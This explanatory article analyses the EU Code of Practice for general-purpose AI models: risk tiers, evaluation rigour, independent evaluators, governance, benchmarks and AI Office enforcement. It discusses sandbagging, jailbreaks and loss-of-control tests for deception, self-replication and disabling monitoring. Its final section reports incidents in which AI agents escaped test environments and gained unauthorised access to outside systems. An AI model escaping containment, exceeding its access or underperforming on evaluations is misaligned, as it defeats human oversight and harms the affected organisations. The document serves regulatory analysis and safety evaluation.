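1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for them. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control over the model.
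2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, evaluating the model, modelling how harm could occur, and estimating the harm's probability and severity.
3. It compares the results with its acceptance criteria, which for those four risks must include risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached.
4. If the risk isn't acceptable, it must not go ahead with the model as it stands. It adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment.

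Suppose a provider defines three tiers of cyberattack capability. A Tier 1 model can help a beginner carry out known attacks. A Tier 2 model can take over at least 20 per cent of a set of simulated company networks without human help. A Tier 3 model can do the same to the better-defended networks of power companies. The provider's Framework allows general release at Tier 1, but restricts Tier 2 models to vetted customers.

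In the first test, the new model takes over 6 of 50 company networks, or 12 per cent. That is below Tier 2, but the Code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertain tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. By the calculation in the section on metrics, the true rate could be as high as 22 per cent. The testers then give the model better tools and more time, and it takes over 11 networks. The first test had understated the model's abilities, so the provider should treat the model as Tier 2.

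The provider explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state which foreseeable conditions would undermine it. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model behaves dangerously in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five shows it.

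Providers must normally give the Office access to the report by the time they release the model. The Office may allow a provider acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the provider promptly sends an interim report with its justification. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed.

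The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from 2 to 15 days, similar to those for high-risk systems. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage.

### What makes an evaluation good enough

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate within the test, for instance because the sample is large enough and the questions weren't in the training data. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these standards, along with portability,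 when no standards for such evaluations existed.

A provider could meet all three standards and still underestimate the model. While the provider of a hiring tool has an incentive to overstate its performance, a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities counts as a pass, so a careless test works in the provider's favour. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means systematically trying to bring out what the model can do. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it at least the tools it will have in expected use. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms during an evaluation.

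Evaluators also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with an attack, either it lacks the ability or its safeguards are working. Evaluators can tell which only by testing a version that doesn't refuse. The provider then has to test the safeguards separately, including against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around them.

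The Code suggests evaluation methods such as question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, but it doesn't prescribe a set. Testing must also include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, because a fixed list of questions covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for evaluation for most risks and methods. That is a short time to recruit people and run a careful uplift study, although it is long for a company racing to release a model.

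METR (2025), an independent evaluator, has released a free template for a Framework. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes guidance for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and improving elicitation.

### Independent evaluators

Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own products, but signatories to the Code must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. There are two exceptions. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator to appoint despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

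External evaluators must be independent of the provider in finances, operations and management. They need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in evaluating models and proper information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

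Deciding who counts as independent is harder. An organisation that earns most of its income from one AI company may hesitate to publish a damaging result. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and suggested changes, including to the criteria for financial independence. The Office published its report on the workshop in October and says its views may still change.

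### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a provider has done this properly if it follows an arrangement like this one, adapted to its risks:

| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
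| Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives in charge of areas such as research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring this work, including risk assessments | An executive who isn't also in charge of research or products |
| Assuring the board that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

In the cyberattack example, this keeps the head of research from also supervising the assessment that could block the model's release. The company must give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible.

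The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. It also compares this division with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A checklist can confirm that a company has a risk officer, but not that this person could stop a profitable release. Records of past disagreements and how the company resolved them would be better evidence of that authority.

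### Why the pass marks differ from those in Article 9

Article 9 and the Code both require acceptance criteria, and both largely let the provider choose them. The Code does more to put the choice on record. A signatory must approve its Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The Office therefore has a dated copy before release, which Article 9 doesn't require. But the provider may finish its evaluations before approving the Framework, so the copy doesn't prove that the provider set the tiers without knowing the results.

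The harms also differ. The CV-screening tool wrongly rejects people often enough for its provider to estimate the rate from 1,000 applications. Nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack in this way. Even for a harmful answer that occurs once in a million requests, the number of error-free cases a provider needs at 95 per cent confidence is:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 3 million

As with the cybersecurity tests described earlier, the calculation doesn't hold for attackers, who choose their requests deliberately. At a billion requests a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 harmful answers daily.

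Uncertainty about probability can dominate an estimate of expected damage. Suppose an attack would cause €10 billion of damage, and experts put its probability at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. The expected damage is then between €1 million and €100 million a year, so a provider could justify very different safeguards depending on which expert it chose.

The Code therefore accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", and requires the tiers to be based on capabilities, which testers can measure. As a result, a tier doesn't measure risk directly. A weaker model that anyone can download may do more harm than a very capable one that only a few vetted customers can use.

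Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, criticises the freedom providers still have to decide, in part, what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This seems a modest and useful step, because the AI Office could then at least see, for example, if one provider stopped testing after three weeks and another after three months.

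### Human control without Article 14

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to models. A model on its own has no screen, stop button or overseer whose performance a provider could test. The Code addresses human control through the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and self-replication.

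A test for loss of control measures whether the model complies with an order to stop, whereas an oversight test for a surgical robot measures whether the surgeon can press the stop button in time. Evaluators might give a model 200 simulated tasks, order it to stop halfway through each one, and count how often it carries on or disables the monitoring. If it always stops, the upper confidence bound on its rate of disobedience is 1.5 per cent. But if the model can detect that it is being tested, the result may not reliably predict how it behaves elsewhere.

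The Code also requires providers to guard against possible insider threats from the model itself. They must isolate models in closed test environments to reduce the risk that the models copy themselves to outside systems, and check training data for signs of tampering. A company that sells an AI agent for a high-risk use would need evidence both that the agent's overseers notice when to stop it and that it then stops.

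### How well benchmarks cover the Code's risks

Public benchmarks are the cheapest source of evidence, but many do not test for some of the capabilities and tendencies the Code lists. Prandi and colleagues used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

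The zero is partly due to the choice of benchmarks. Most of the six measure general knowledge, reasoning or social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, as well as a biosecurity test that appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. Their result shows that a provider can't rely on the usual general benchmarks to test for these dangers, but AI companies may still test for them in other ways.

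In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) instead selected 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks, sorted them by the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models. Because models may have seen the published questions in training, only altered versions count towards the score. Some versions change the wording or framing, and others place the request in a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to finish a task.

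When Emmerson and colleagues scored each item by its worst result instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. A model can thus refuse most versions of a dangerous request but comply with one, which may be enough for an attacker. Some of the drop may have another cause, since a human rater found that only 83 per cent of sampled changes preserved the original harm.

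Their dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight given to capability, then:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose a capable model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker one has *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. If capability doesn't count, the capable model scores higher, 80 to 50. If *w* is 0.5, the weaker model scores higher, 63 to 57, even though neither model has changed and no test has been repeated.

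Emmerson and colleagues stress that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent. The safety score also mainly reflects how readily a model behaves harmfully, whereas the Code's tiers depend on what the model can do, so a provider would need separate capability tests to place its model in a tier.

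### From a model to a hiring tool

Suppose the CV-screening tool runs on another company's language model. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give the tool's provider enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties. The required minimum includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and information about the data, but doesn't expressly include evaluation results. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* describes a form in the code's Transparency chapter where providers can record the necessary information in one place.

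Providers send the Model Report, with the detailed evaluation results, to the AI Office. The Code requires a public summary only where it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give the Article 53 information to companies that build on their models, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Even the full Model Report would be of limited use to the tool's provider, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show whether it misreads two-column CVs. The provider still has to measure wrongful rejections, compare groups, test robustness and observe recruiters. This evaluation must cover the whole tool, including its instructions to the model, its file reader and its screen.

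An update to the model can make the tool fail a test it had passed. In its latest test, the tool wrongly marked 35 of 1,000 qualified applicants "not recommended", which met the 5 per cent limit. If the model's provider releases a new version and the tool now wrongly marks 45, the observed rate is still below 5 per cent, but the upper confidence bound is about 5.7 per cent, so the tool fails. The model's systemic risk may not have changed, in which case the tool's provider would not learn of the problem from the Model Report. The tool's provider should keep using a fixed version of the model where it can, and repeat its tests before switching to a new one.

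A general-purpose chatbot or agent can also be a high-risk system. According to *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines treat it as high-risk unless the provider's documents consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. For example, the exclusion isn't consistent if the terms of use forbid hiring decisions but an advertisement shows a recruiter ranking candidates with the chatbot. Hogan Lovells calls this approach a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

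The draft also prevents providers from avoiding the rules by splitting work among several agents. For example, one agent might read CVs, another compare them and a third draft the rejections. The Commission would assess the three as a single system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

Many providers will probably exclude high-risk uses rather than test for all of them. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants despite the exclusion may have to do the testing itself, without technical help from the provider (see the opening section).

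### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate. The Office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself, and finally request measures such as corrections or risk mitigation.

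According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the Office may discuss internal testing and safeguards with the provider.

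A provider that refuses access risks a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so cutting evaluations to save money is not worth the risk if the Office is likely to notice.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on models and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs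 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Insufficient information is also one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, but only requests for information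 have been reported so far.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers disagree on the answer, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before release. The Code reaches further because signatories promise to manage systemic risks during development too, and to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.
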